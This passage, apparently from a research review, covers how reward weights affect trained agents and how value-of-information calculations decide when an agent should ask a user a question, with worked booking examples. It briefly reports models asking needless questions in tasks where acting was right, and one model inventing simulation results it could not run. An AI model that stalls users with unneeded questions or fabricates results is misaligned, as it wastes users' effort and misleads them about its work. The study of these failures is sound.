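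*Deep reinforcement learning with spatial and temporal awareness for active boundary control* (Cavallazzi, Pérez Cuadrado and Pinelli, 2026) compares the effect of changing reward weights with the effect of changing the random seed. The agents try to suppress convection in a heated fluid by adjusting the temperature along a wall. Two reward weights penalise abrupt changes in control, one between neighbouring sections of the wall and the other over time. The researchers multiplied and divided each weight by ten, and trained agents on the original weights with three seeds. Their measure of convection, which is 2.48 without control, stayed between 1.851 and 1.914 across the hundredfold range of either weight. When only the seed changed, it ranged from 1.834 to 2.111.

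Raising the weight on neighbouring sections still made the agent's control pattern smoother, reducing its roughness from 0.729 to 0.245. This weight therefore matters to an owner who worries about wear on the heaters, though an owner who cares only about convection can ignore it.

*ProSR* (2026) reports the same pattern in a model that answers questions about images. Halving or doubling either of two reward weights left the average test score between 68.5 and 69.3, but halving one of them raised a measure of unreliable reasoning about elevenfold, from 0.0017 to 0.0186.

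These experiments vary a reward weight but judge the results by a fixed measure. The researchers already know that they want a high data rate or a high test score, and they treat the weight as a setting that helps the agent get there. For an agent that is unsure what its user values, the weight is part of what defines a good result. A test score that stays flat as the weight changes therefore doesn't show that the agent can skip asking what the user values.

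### Dependence on the range

In *AirNav*, Cai, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fly a drone through a city by following written directions. They varied two of the reward's five weights, those for approaching the next waypoint and for facing the right way, setting each to 0.5, 1 or 2. Success rates for the nine combinations ranged from 50.42% to 51.82%, a spread of 1.4 percentage points. When they removed both terms from the reward, success fell to 46.00%, which widened the spread to 5.82 points, about four times as large.

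The dependence on range is sharper in a study of simulated arm movements. For *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained a model of a human arm with 26 muscles to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a screen. The reward combines a bonus for pressing the right button, a penalty for distance from it and an optional penalty for effort. Without the effort penalty, the arm achieved 100% success at every bonus weight they tried from 0.5 to 100. At 0.25, it moved towards the button but usually failed to press it.

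The standard bonus weight was 8. A tornado diagram would very probably show no bar for the bonus if it varied that weight by 20% either way, or even from 0.5 to 100. If the range started at 0.25, the bonus would appear near the top.

Some studies vary their reward weights over such different ranges that the results can't be used to rank the weights. *MAT-Agent* (2025) varies one weight between 0.1 and 0.5, a factor of five, and another only between 1.0 and 1.2. The researchers chose their ranges to test their own designs, but for elicitation the range should come from the agent's prior.

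Agents can also fail in training even when the best policy hasn't changed. When Selder and colleagues rewarded the arm only with the bonus, the best policy was still to press the right button, but the trained agents mostly succeeded only with the green one. Raising the bonus weight didn't help, and it couldn't have changed the best policy because it only rescaled the whole reward. The agents needed more guidance during training, which a user couldn't have provided by saying how much a button press was worth.

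Xu proved that an optimal policy can change abruptly when actions are nearly tied for best. Xu also reports retraining a language model on several reward models at once, and a slight change to one reward model changed the language model's performance substantially. Retraining alone can't show whether such a change comes from a near-tie or from unstable training.

### Interactions between weights

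Changing one reward weight at a time misses any effect that depends on the value of another weight, which can lead an analyst to dismiss a weight that matters. In the button task, varying the distance weight between 0.1 and 10 made little difference when the reward had no effort penalty. With an effort penalty on joint acceleration, a distance weight of 0.2 or less could leave the arm outstretched without touching the button.

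The best value for a weight can also depend on settings outside the reward. In *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, Jia and How (2026) adjust a robot's planned movements to suit preferences that its training didn't cover. In one test, the best weight depended on how strongly they applied the adjustment.

Testing every combination of values avoids the problem. The drone study did this for its two weights, so one can split the variance of its nine success rates as for Sobol indices. One weight accounts for 65% of the variance, the other for 33% and their interaction for 2%, so a one-at-a-time test would have missed almost nothing here. But the success rates barely vary. Their standard deviation is 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

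### The cost of retraining

A grid of three values for each of the drone's five weights would require training 3⁵ = 243 agents. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training times for standard test problems, from about 50 minutes for a simulated hopping robot to 5 hours 20 minutes for a video game. At those speeds, training 243 agents one after another would take between 8 and 54 days.

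Selder and colleagues needed 12 to 72 hours to train each arm policy and released 517 policies. At that rate, a single machine would take between eight months and four years to train them all. They began with seven seeds for each reward, then cut to three or one because most results varied little.

Stopping training early, as in the satellite study, saves compute, but the results then depend on how fast the agent learns as well as how well it eventually performs. In the button task, agents trained with bonus weights of 8, 50 and 100 all reached full success, after about 12, 17 and 24 million training steps respectively. If the experiment had stopped at 15 million steps, only the agent with a weight of 8 would have reached full success, and the weight would have seemed to affect final performance.

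Short runs are also noisy. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) describes 14 shortened runs. Three repeated the standard settings to measure chance variation, and the other eleven each changed one training setting. None of the eleven changed a reward weight, but the same caution applies to experiments that do, because the paper attributes the pattern in its results to short-run variation.

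Jia and How modify the movements a trained network generates instead of retraining it. In one delivery example, this cut the distance the robot travelled on grass from 28.3 metres to zero. A developer could use such a method to try many preferences with little computation, but probably only if the desired behaviours are close to those the network can already produce.

### A polynomial in place of retraining

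Another way to save effort is to train a few dozen agents and estimate how the rest would have behaved. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Ubaru and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates*, do this for generative flow networks. These agents build an object step by step and aim to produce each possible object with a probability proportional to its reward. In the main example, the object is a recipe for a chemical reaction and the reward depends on its predicted yield. The method has five steps:

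1. Create a set of plausible rewards. The researchers trained many yield predictors, each on a different random 30% of 4,599 measured reactions, so the predictors disagree where data are missing.
2. Train one agent on each reward. They used 50 agents to fit the polynomial and kept another 100 to test it.
3. Compress the rewards. Each reward is a long list of predicted yields. Principal component analysis finds the patterns along which these lists differ most, and a few scores, μ₁, μ₂ and so on, then stand for each reward. The chemistry example uses five.
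4. Fit a polynomial from the scores to the agent's behaviour. If pₖ is the probability of action k at some step and p₀ is the probability of a reference action, the polynomial predicts log(pₖ / p₀). Working with this log-ratio ensures that the predicted probabilities are positive and add up to one.
5. Calculate the Sobol indices from the polynomial's coefficients.

The last step is easy because the method builds the polynomial from terms that are uncorrelated and have a variance of one, provided that the scores are independent and normally distributed. The variance of the log-ratio is then the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out the constant. Suppose the fitted polynomial for the travel agent were

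log(p_flight / p_train) = 1 + 2μ₁ + μ₂ + μ₁μ₂

The variance is 2² + 1² + 1² = 6. The first-order index is 4/6 (67%) for μ₁ and 1/6 (17%) for μ₂. The remaining 17% of the variance comes from their interaction. The analyst doesn't need to train or sample anything further.

Generative flow networks suit this method because their probabilities change gradually with the reward. A low-degree polynomial would poorly fit an agent that always took the best action, because its choice would switch abruptly when two actions were nearly tied.

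### Results for chemistry and arithmetic

The chemistry agent chooses a catalyst, a base, an aryl halide and an additive, in that order. The variance of its policy was 71.3 for the catalyst and 179.2 for the additive. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues conclude that a chemist can trust the agent's choice of catalyst but should test additives further.

There are 24 additives and only four catalysts, so if the figures add up the variance over all the options, part of the gap is due to the number of options. The figures are also variances of a log-ratio. If 71.3 refers to a single ratio, one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds by about 4,600. A change that large could reverse a choice favored at two to one, but not one favored at a billion to one. A large variance in the log-ratio may therefore leave the decision unchanged, like a wide tornado bar that stays on one side of zero.

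To test the polynomial, the researchers calculated 95% intervals for the action probabilities and counted how many of the 100 test agents fell inside them. The share was 1.00 for the catalyst and the base, 0.97 for the aryl halide and 0.77 for the additive. The polynomial is therefore least reliable for the additive, the choice it identifies as most sensitive. One passage in the paper assigns the same four figures to intervals of 50%, 80%, 90% and 95%, which must be a mistake, since a wider interval can't contain fewer agents. A stricter test compared the full distributions of probabilities and found a detectable difference for all 47 options.

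The polynomial's predicted probabilities had an average error of 0.153, compared with 0.041 for a small neural network and 0.027 for a Gaussian process fitted to the same agents. The researchers attributed the polynomial's larger error to having only 50 agents to fit 56 terms. In a protein signalling task with 30 agents and only two scores, the polynomial was the most accurate of the three, with an error of 0.016.

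They also tried a small task that resembles training a language model. An agent writes arithmetic expressions one symbol at a time from a vocabulary of 17, and a second network, the reward model, scores them. The reward model learns from only 20 labelled examples, so different examples produce different rewards. They fitted the polynomial to 30 agents and tested it on 50. The average score had the most influence on the first symbols, and the spread of scores between problems mattered more later on. The 95% intervals contained only 68% of the test results.

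The polynomial also predicted that the agent stops writing at high confidence under some reward models and at only moderate confidence under others. A Sobol index would not have revealed these two groups.

Once fitted, the polynomial generated 10,000 policies for the arithmetic task in 0.049 seconds. The researchers estimate that this is about 33,000 times faster than retraining the test agents, and that the speedup for the chemistry task is 14,000 times. These figures exclude the time spent training the agents used to fit the polynomial, and the networks were tiny. If each agent took as long to train as Selder's arm policies, the first 50 would take between 25 and 150 days on one machine.

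### Components that nobody can answer questions about

The compression discards most of the variation between rewards. The five scores in the chemistry task retain 30.1% of it, and the two in the arithmetic task retain 24.4%. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues argue that the discarded variation hardly affects the agents' behaviour, because otherwise the intervals would be too narrow. But the intervals were too narrow for the choice of additive and for the arithmetic task, so by the same reasoning the discarded variation may well matter there.

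The scores are also of little use for choosing questions to ask a person, because each one is a statistical mixture of many predictions. A chemist can use such a score to decide which reactions to run next, but a traveller cannot say how much they value a principal component of their preferences.

If an agent's reward has named weights, an analyst could skip the compression and fit the polynomial to the weights directly. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues do something similar when a task has natural parameters. For the satellite's five weights, a polynomial with powers up to three has 56 terms, so fitting it would require at least 57 trained agents. The eight weights in the Lunar Lander experiment would give 165 terms. The prior would also have to treat the weights as independent, because the indices became unreliable when the researchers added correlations.

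### From changes in behaviour to losses for the user

Even with named weights, the indices would measure how much the agent's behaviour varies, not how much the user loses. Suppose a user is equally likely to prefer a window or an aisle seat, and getting the right one is worth 20p. There is also a 2% chance that the user hates night flights enough to lose £100 by taking one; otherwise, they gain £3 from the lower fare. If the agent were retrained for each possible user, the variance in its choice of seat would be about 13 times the variance in its choice of flight. But the EVPPI is 10p for the seat preference and £2 for the night-flight preference.

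None of these retraining studies calculates an EVPPI. Someone may have calculated one for a trained policy, but there is no clear example in the research on reward weights or on Sobol indices for policies. The closest is the driving experiment by Myers and colleagues, who used trained policies to estimate the value of asking particular questions, but not the value of learning each preference.

If the reward is a weighted sum, a developer who has already trained agents on many plausible rewards could calculate EVPPIs without training more. The developer would run each policy many times, record its average discounted total for each term of the reward, and use these totals to calculate the policy's value under several thousand sets of weights drawn from the prior. With the policies as the options, regression then gives the EVPPI of each weight, as it did for the train and the flight.

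The result applies to an agent that can choose only from the policies on the list, so the list should cover the full range of plausible weights. This calculation would also reduce the effect of unlucky seeds. If training on one set of weights happens to produce a bad policy, the agent can use a better policy from the list for users with those weights, and the failure isn't mistaken for an effect of the weights.

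## Language-model agents that ask, and people who answer

An agent built on a language model can act on a preference stated in words, so a new preference doesn't require retraining. The model can also suggest the inputs for a value-of-information calculation, which are the possible meanings of a vague request, how likely each one is, and how well each possible action would suit each meaning.

The calculation is older than language models. Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, proposed it for agents that negotiate for a user, such as a thermostat that trades comfort for payments from the electricity grid. Their agent keeps asking about the user's preferences only while the benefit of another question outweighs the bother to the user.

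### Working out whether to ask

A language-model agent can estimate the value of a question in four steps:

1. It lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It scores every available action under every possibility and finds the action with the highest expected score.
3. For each candidate question, it imagines the possible answers, estimates how likely each one is, updates its probabilities and finds the best action again.
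4. The average improvement is the question's EVSI. If the best question's EVSI exceeds the cost to the user, the agent asks it and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel for a conference and gives no other details. For each kind of user, the table shows the probability the agent assigns to that kind and its scores for three hotels, in pounds of benefit to the user. The last column is the chance that such a user would say "yes" if the agent asked whether they need to be close to the venue.

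| What the user wants | Probability | Venue hotel | Park hotel | Budget hotel | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short walk to the venue | 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Quiet | 0.3 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 0.2 |
| A low price | 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.2 |

If the agent books at once, it chooses the venue hotel, which has an expected score of £25. If it asks about the venue first, it expects a "yes" with probability 0.55. After a "yes" it would book the venue hotel, worth £34.55 on average, and after a "no" it would book the park hotel, worth £27.11. The average over both answers is £31.20, so the question is worth £6.20. Asking whether price is the main concern is worth £3.90 if 10% of the answers are wrong.

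If each question costs the user £2 of effort, the agent should ask about the venue first. If the answer is "yes", asking about price is worth nothing because the venue hotel remains the best choice whatever the user says, so the agent books it. If the answer is "no", asking about price is worth £7.89, so the agent should ask that too.

*CATWAY* (2026) applies the same rule to robots. A robot should ask only if the answer will reduce the expected cost of its decision by more than the cost of asking. The cost of asking is fixed by default, and a variant adds the cost of the mistakes the robot expects to make even with an answer.

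### Four tasks without live users

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information: A Framework for Human-Agent Communication*, tested this calculation with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents guessed one of 100 animals, diagnosed one of 15 diseases, chose a flight for a traveller and shopped online using instructions with details removed. The researchers report no tests with live users. The medical cases came from real conversations between doctors and patients, and the dataset included a reward function for each traveller. The models stated the probabilities, while the researchers set the stakes, giving 1 point for the right animal and 10 for the right diagnosis.

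They compared the value-based method with four alternatives: acting at once, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it needed to, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. They tuned the number of questions and the threshold for each task. By their count, the value-based method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores on the animal and medical tasks combined, after subtracting the penalty for asking questions.

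| Cost per question | Value-based method | Best alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | −0.96 |

The gain of 1.36 points is the largest the researchers report. The published accuracies and question counts imply that each score is a total for ten animal games and one diagnosis, with a maximum of 20, so the gain is about 0.12 points per conversation. The gain is only 0.26 points in the paper's detailed results for the same model, tasks and cost, where the value-based method scores 4.05 and the best alternative 3.79. The strategy of always asking five questions scores 3.65 in one set of results and 1.75 in the other, so variation between runs could account for the 1.36-point gain.

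The method lost at the two highest question costs. At 0.20 per question, the agent would have done better by asking nothing. An agent with accurate probabilities and scores would not lose on average by following the rule, so this agent probably overestimated the value of its questions.

The flight task gives better evidence that the method needs fewer questions, and is also the closest to learning reward parameters. GPT-4.1 had to work out how a traveller valued eight features, such as price and number of stops, from five earlier choices. With the value-based method, it earned a reward of 0.36 after an average of 1.49 questions, the same reward as when it asked four questions every time.

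One medical case shows why a fixed confidence threshold works badly across tasks. After nine questions, the model was 90% confident in a wrong diagnosis, irritable bowel syndrome. A 90% threshold would have ended the conversation there. But with 10 points at stake, a 10% chance of error makes perfect information worth up to 1 point. The agent valued its next question at 0.70 points, far above the 0.05-point penalty for asking, so it kept asking. In the animal game, perfect information would have been worth at most 0.1 points at the same 10% chance of error.

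### Acting first and being corrected

Instead of asking, the agent can learn what a user wants by acting and letting the user object. Suppose it can hold a hotel room without charge, and the user will correct a wrong choice at a cost of £3 in effort, after which the agent books the right hotel. Holding the venue hotel at once is worth 40 − 0.5 × 3 = £38.50. Asking about the venue first costs £2 and reduces the chance of a wrong choice from 50% to 31%, which gives 40 − 2 − 0.31 × 3 = £37.07. The agent should therefore act first unless a correction costs more than about £10.50, for instance because the hotel charges for cancellation.

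*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that makes this comparison. In the paper's question-answering task, a language model proposes five interpretations of an ambiguous question and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The agent converts these scores into probabilities. The model also scores the possible replies and simulates the user's answers and corrections. Messages over a word limit incur a penalty that rises with their length.

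A different language model, GPT-4o-mini, acted as the user in the experiments. It was given the intended meaning and also scored correctness from 0 to 1. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, at the most generous word limits.

| Method | Questions if the first reply is final | Correctness | Questions plus corrections if the user can object | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 5.57 | 0.553 | 3.85 | 0.562 |
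| Information gain | 9.06 | 0.536 | 10.21 | 0.556 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 3.80 | 0.541 | 5.09 | 0.568 |
| No questions | 0 | 0.495 | | |

The agents differ little in correctness, so the main benefit is fewer interruptions. When the user could object, the value-based agent relied on objections and asked less, while the other agents demanded more of the user in total. This pattern did not hold at the tightest word limits, where the total rose from 1.94 to 2.24.

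Giving a model more time to reason didn't substitute for the calculation. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, and its answers didn't consistently improve.

In the other task, an agent had to cook meals for simulated people with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. Given examples of other people's preferences, the value-based agent satisfied 56% of new people's preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. These scores weight all preferences equally.

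Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also checked their simulated user against nine human annotators, who read conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. The annotators agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but with only 8 of its 18 rejections. In six cases, the simulated user rejected an answer that seemed satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users may therefore let some mistakes pass, which makes acting first riskier. In the hotel example, the agent should ask first if users would notice fewer than about three in four wrong bookings.

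The method also did well when a fifth of the simulated user's replies were dismissive, such as "Just go with your best guess." An agent can recognise such a reply as uninformative. The experiments didn't include replies that were confident and wrong.

### Recognising that no question is needed

If one action is best whatever the user prefers, the EVPI is zero and the agent should act. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models recognise this. Their 4,320 tasks involved allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching pairs. In half, an acceptable action was available despite any missing information. In the rest, the model had to ask about a preference, ask about the group's objective, or propose the smallest change to constraints that could not all be met. Exact solvers determined the right responses, so the tasks needed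 no users, probabilities or utilities.

GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response in 92.6% of tasks. It made 303 of its 321 errors in tasks where it should simply have acted, and it erred in 14% of those tasks. Claude 5 Sonnet had a similar pattern, with 468 of its 551 errors in such tasks. The models usually recognised when a question was necessary, but they also often asked unnecessary ones.

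The wording of the instructions had a large effect. On a separate set of 540 pairs of similar tasks, where the model should act in one and not in the other, GPT-6 Astra got both right in 77% of pairs. This rose to 98% when Li and colleagues spelled out what each kind of response had to contain. Many of the needless questions therefore came from how the researchers worded the task, and a developer could easily prevent them with clearer instructions.

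A developer can skip the calculation and ask the model whether a piece of information is worth pursuing, but models often disagree. In *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, De Lima and Yang (2026) put this question to 11 open-weight models, using 142 short arguments about public controversies and 71 possible topics of enquiry. They took the probability of a "yes" as each model's score. Most correlations between two models' scores were between 0.20 and 0.60. Three models scored one argument about multi-party systems at 0.97 or higher for its usefulness to an enquiry into collectivism, while the three Qwen models scored it close to zero.

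These differences affected simulated interviews. Over 100 questions, one model covered 23 topics on average and another covered 45. The choice of model can therefore determine what an agent asks about when nobody has specified what the information is for. The experiment can't show which model asked better questions, because the simulated respondent confirmed each view at random and the interview led to no decision.

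The models also needed to be told that repetition is wasteful. When the prompt included this instruction, Qwen2.5-14B's average score for information very similar to something already confirmed fell from 0.82 to 0.26 once it saw the earlier answers. With a neutral prompt, the score hardly changed. An EVSI calculation gives no value to an answer the agent already has, even without such an instruction, because that answer can't change the agent's decision.

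### How far to trust the model's probabilities and scores

The calculated value of a question can be badly wrong if the model's inputs are wrong. Suppose the model in the hotel example is overconfident and gives a probability of 0.8 to the user wanting a short walk, dividing the rest in the same proportions as before. The question about the venue then appears worth only £1.28, less than its £2 cost. The agent books the venue hotel without asking, and the user misses out on an expected £4.20.

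Inconsistent updating can have the opposite effect. Under Bayes' rule, the agent's probabilities after each possible answer must average out to its original probabilities. Dong and colleagues don't enforce this, because they ask the model to restate its probabilities after each imagined answer. Suppose the agent considers asking whether the user takes sugar in coffee, and the model raises the probability of a short walk from 0.5 to 0.7 whatever the answer. The question then appears worth £6, almost as much as the one about the venue. A program could catch the error by checking the average, or prevent it by calculating updates from the model's estimate of how each kind of user would answer.

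*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) measured how well language models update their beliefs. When models gave related probabilities in separate conversations, their answers broke the basic rules of probability in more than half of cases for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30. An agent should therefore get related estimates in the same conversation when possible.

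They also had models play 20 Questions and identify fictional proteins from experiments. Without reasoning, every model gave the right answer a final probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent did. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent on the simpler protein task. On a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro invented simulation results when it couldn't run code, but matched the ideal agent when it could.

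Accurate beliefs don't guarantee good decisions. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's loss into the part caused by wrong beliefs and the part caused by choosing badly given those beliefs. When GPT-5.5 was given the probabilities and its reasoning was turned off, it chose the best action 87% to 90% of the time. With reasoning on, it did so reliably, and wrong beliefs became the main source of loss as the evidence grew more complicated. A developer can avoid arithmetic errors by having the model supply the estimates and ordinary code calculate the EVSI.

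Newer models are better in some of these respects. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that the most capable models are much less prone to give incompatible answers when the same question is framed differently. Long conversations are still a concern, since *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' belief updates moved further from Bayes' rule as an interaction went on.

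However, a model can't learn how much a stranger dislikes a noisy room just by reasoning better. In these studies, the stakes came from the researchers, a dataset or a model's own scores. Scoring every reply from 0 to 10 against each possible intent also assumes that all intents matter equally, which is again the problem of a common scale.

### When people think a question is worth asking

People also weigh uncertainty against cost when they decide whether to ask. In *Act or Clarify?* (2026), Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues had 125 people imagine situations such as tending a bar where a customer asks what drinks there are. Participants could list every drink, list only the kind the customer probably wanted, or ask what the customer was looking for.

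In the researchers' model of this choice, a helpful answer is worth 1 and an unhelpful one 0. ε is the chance that the customer wants the less likely kind of drink, and δ is the effort of listing everything. Guessing loses ε on average and listing everything loses δ, so the EVPI is the smaller of the two. A question is valuable only if the bartender is unsure and the list is long. Consistent with this, uncertainty made participants more likely to ask when there were many drinks, but had no clear effect when there were few.

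Another 120 people rated how likely they would be to ask before following an instruction, on a scale from 0 to 100. Having two possible interpretations instead of one raised the rating by about 20 points, but a third interpretation added nothing. Higher stakes added only about 4 points, although the possible mistakes ranged from opening the wrong cupboard to breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. If users expect an agent to ask when they would, an agent that follows EVSI strictly may surprise them.

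### Why the value of an answer depends on how people answer

An overall error rate isn't enough to calculate EVSI, because it matters who makes the errors.

Return to the choice between the train and the flight, and suppose the agent asks "flight or train?" Many methods assume that people choose the better option more reliably when its advantage is larger. A common version is the logistic model, which gives

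Pr(user answers "flight") = 1 / (1 + exp(−lead / scale))

where the lead is the flight's advantage for that user. With a scale of £5, the answers are as follows.

| User | Share of users | Flight's lead | Chance of answering "train" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes flying and early arrival | 45% | £15 | 5% |
| Likes flying but not early arrival | 45% | £3 | 35% |
| Dislikes flying | 10% | −£35 or −£47 | over 99% |

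About 18% of users answer wrongly, but the question is still worth £3.30 out of a possible £4.10 because most of those users lose only £3 by their mistake. If all users were equally likely to answer wrongly, at the same overall rate, the question would be worth £1.89.

The direction of errors matters as well. Suppose the agent asks whether the user strongly dislikes flying. Let d be the share of people who dislike it but deny it, and f the share of people who like it but claim not to. As long as the result is positive, the EVSI in pounds is

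4.1 − 4.1d − 8.1f

If 30% of those who dislike flying are too embarrassed to admit it, the question is still worth £2.87. If 30% of those who like flying complain about it because their last flight was late, the question is worth only £1.67. Exaggerated complaints lower its value more because nine in ten users like flying.

### Bringing people's answers closer to the assumed model

People may also judge options by a different standard from the one the agent assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied this with a game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move and gains 1 per coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Participants compared pairs of short clips. Most methods assume that people prefer the clip that collects more reward, but people may instead prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose moves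 are closer to the best possible play.

Suppose one clip shows the vehicle collecting two coins in three moves while driving away from the goal, and another shows it making three moves straight towards the goal. The first clip scores −1 point and the second −3, so under the logistic model with a scale of 1, a person who counts points prefers the first clip 88% of the time. If the detour lowers the final score by 4 points, a person who judges by regret prefers the first clip only 2% of the time. An agent that assumes the wrong standard will learn the wrong reward, even when the person's answers are sensible.

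The researchers tried to change how people answered without changing the reward. They had taught the human participants the game's reward function, so the experiments measured how people apply a known reward, not what they personally value.

Displaying each clip's points or regret brought people's answers significantly closer to the matching model, with about 40 people in each group. An agent can't do this in practice, because it would need to know the reward already. Training people to use one of these two standards, with ten people in each group, also brought answers closer to the matching model, but it improved the learned rewards only for regret. Rewording the question had significant effects only for some standards in some settings.

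In a new game, people trained to count points still did so more than untrained people, but training in regret had no significant effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since people in the regret group reported more trouble concentrating. Untrained people were also already closer to the regret model than to the points model, so regret training had less to improve. If an agent can take only a little of its user's time, it may be easier to assume the standard people naturally use than to teach them another.

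### Easy questions and revealing ones

If people answer more reliably when the options are further apart, an agent can sometimes get a better answer by asking about hypothetical options. Suppose it asks, "If the flight were £16 cheaper, would you take the flight or the train?" At that price, everyone who likes flying would prefer the flight and everyone who dislikes it would prefer the train, by at least £19 in each case. Under the same logistic model, only about 1% of users answer wrongly, and the question is worth £4.01, compared with £3.30 for the question about the real options.

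A good question is easy for each user to answer, but different users answer it differently. If the agent offered a discount of £100, everyone would choose the flight and the agent would learn nothing from the answer.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves a related result about learning from decisions that people make anyway. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, so that decision reveals nothing about how someone weighs freedom against public health. If the traveller has symptoms but no test result, people with different priorities may decide differently.

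The setting is a decision with two options and two possible mistakes. Let c be the loss from acting when one shouldn't, and 1 − c the loss from failing to act when one should. A person who minimises expected loss acts whenever the probability that action is needed is at least c. An observer can therefore find c by finding the probability at which the person starts to act. If every case is certain, the probabilities are all 0 or 1, and the observer can tell only that c lies somewhere between them.

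The same method could reveal the cost a traveller assigns to a missed connection. Suppose a tight connection saves £12. A traveller who accepts it when the chance of missing it is 10% but refuses at 20% must put the cost of missing it at between £60 and £120. The traveller's choices between certain outcomes would reveal only whether that cost is above £12.

The number of decisions needed to find c to within ε grows in proportion to 1 / (p ε), where p measures how common cases with probabilities near c are. If all probabilities are equally common, 72 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near c are a tenth as common, it takes about 740. An agent that can pose its own cases could halve the range of possible values with each question and finish in four questions, if the answers are right. But Laidlaw and Russell warn that people may judge a described situation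 differently from one they experience. Their result is theoretical, and they collected no human data. The result also covers some people who decide imperfectly, such as those who ignore part of the evidence, but it assumes they do so consistently.

### When the less important parameter is the better question

Differences in error and effort can reverse the order in which an agent should ask about two parameters. In the original booking, an answer with error rate e is worth 4.1 − 12.2e pounds if it is about flying and 1 − 6e pounds if it is about early arrival, with a minimum of zero in each case.

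Suppose people find it easy to say whether they like arriving early, but have to think harder about flying and answer less reliably.

| | Attitude to flying | Early arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a perfect answer | £4.10 | £1.00 |
| Error rate | 25% | 5% |
| Value of the actual answer | £1.05 | £0.70 |
| Cost of the user's effort | £0.80 | £0.10 |
| Net value | £0.25 | £0.60 |

The agent should ask about early arrival. It takes the differences in both error rates and effort to reverse the ranking. With these error rates but equal effort, the question about flying would still be better by 35p, and with perfect answers and these costs it would be better by £2.40.

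Before asking about early arrival instead, the agent should consider rewording its question about flying. If clearer wording reduced the error rate from 25% to 15%, the answer would be worth £1.22 more, which is more than a perfect answer about early arrival would be worth.
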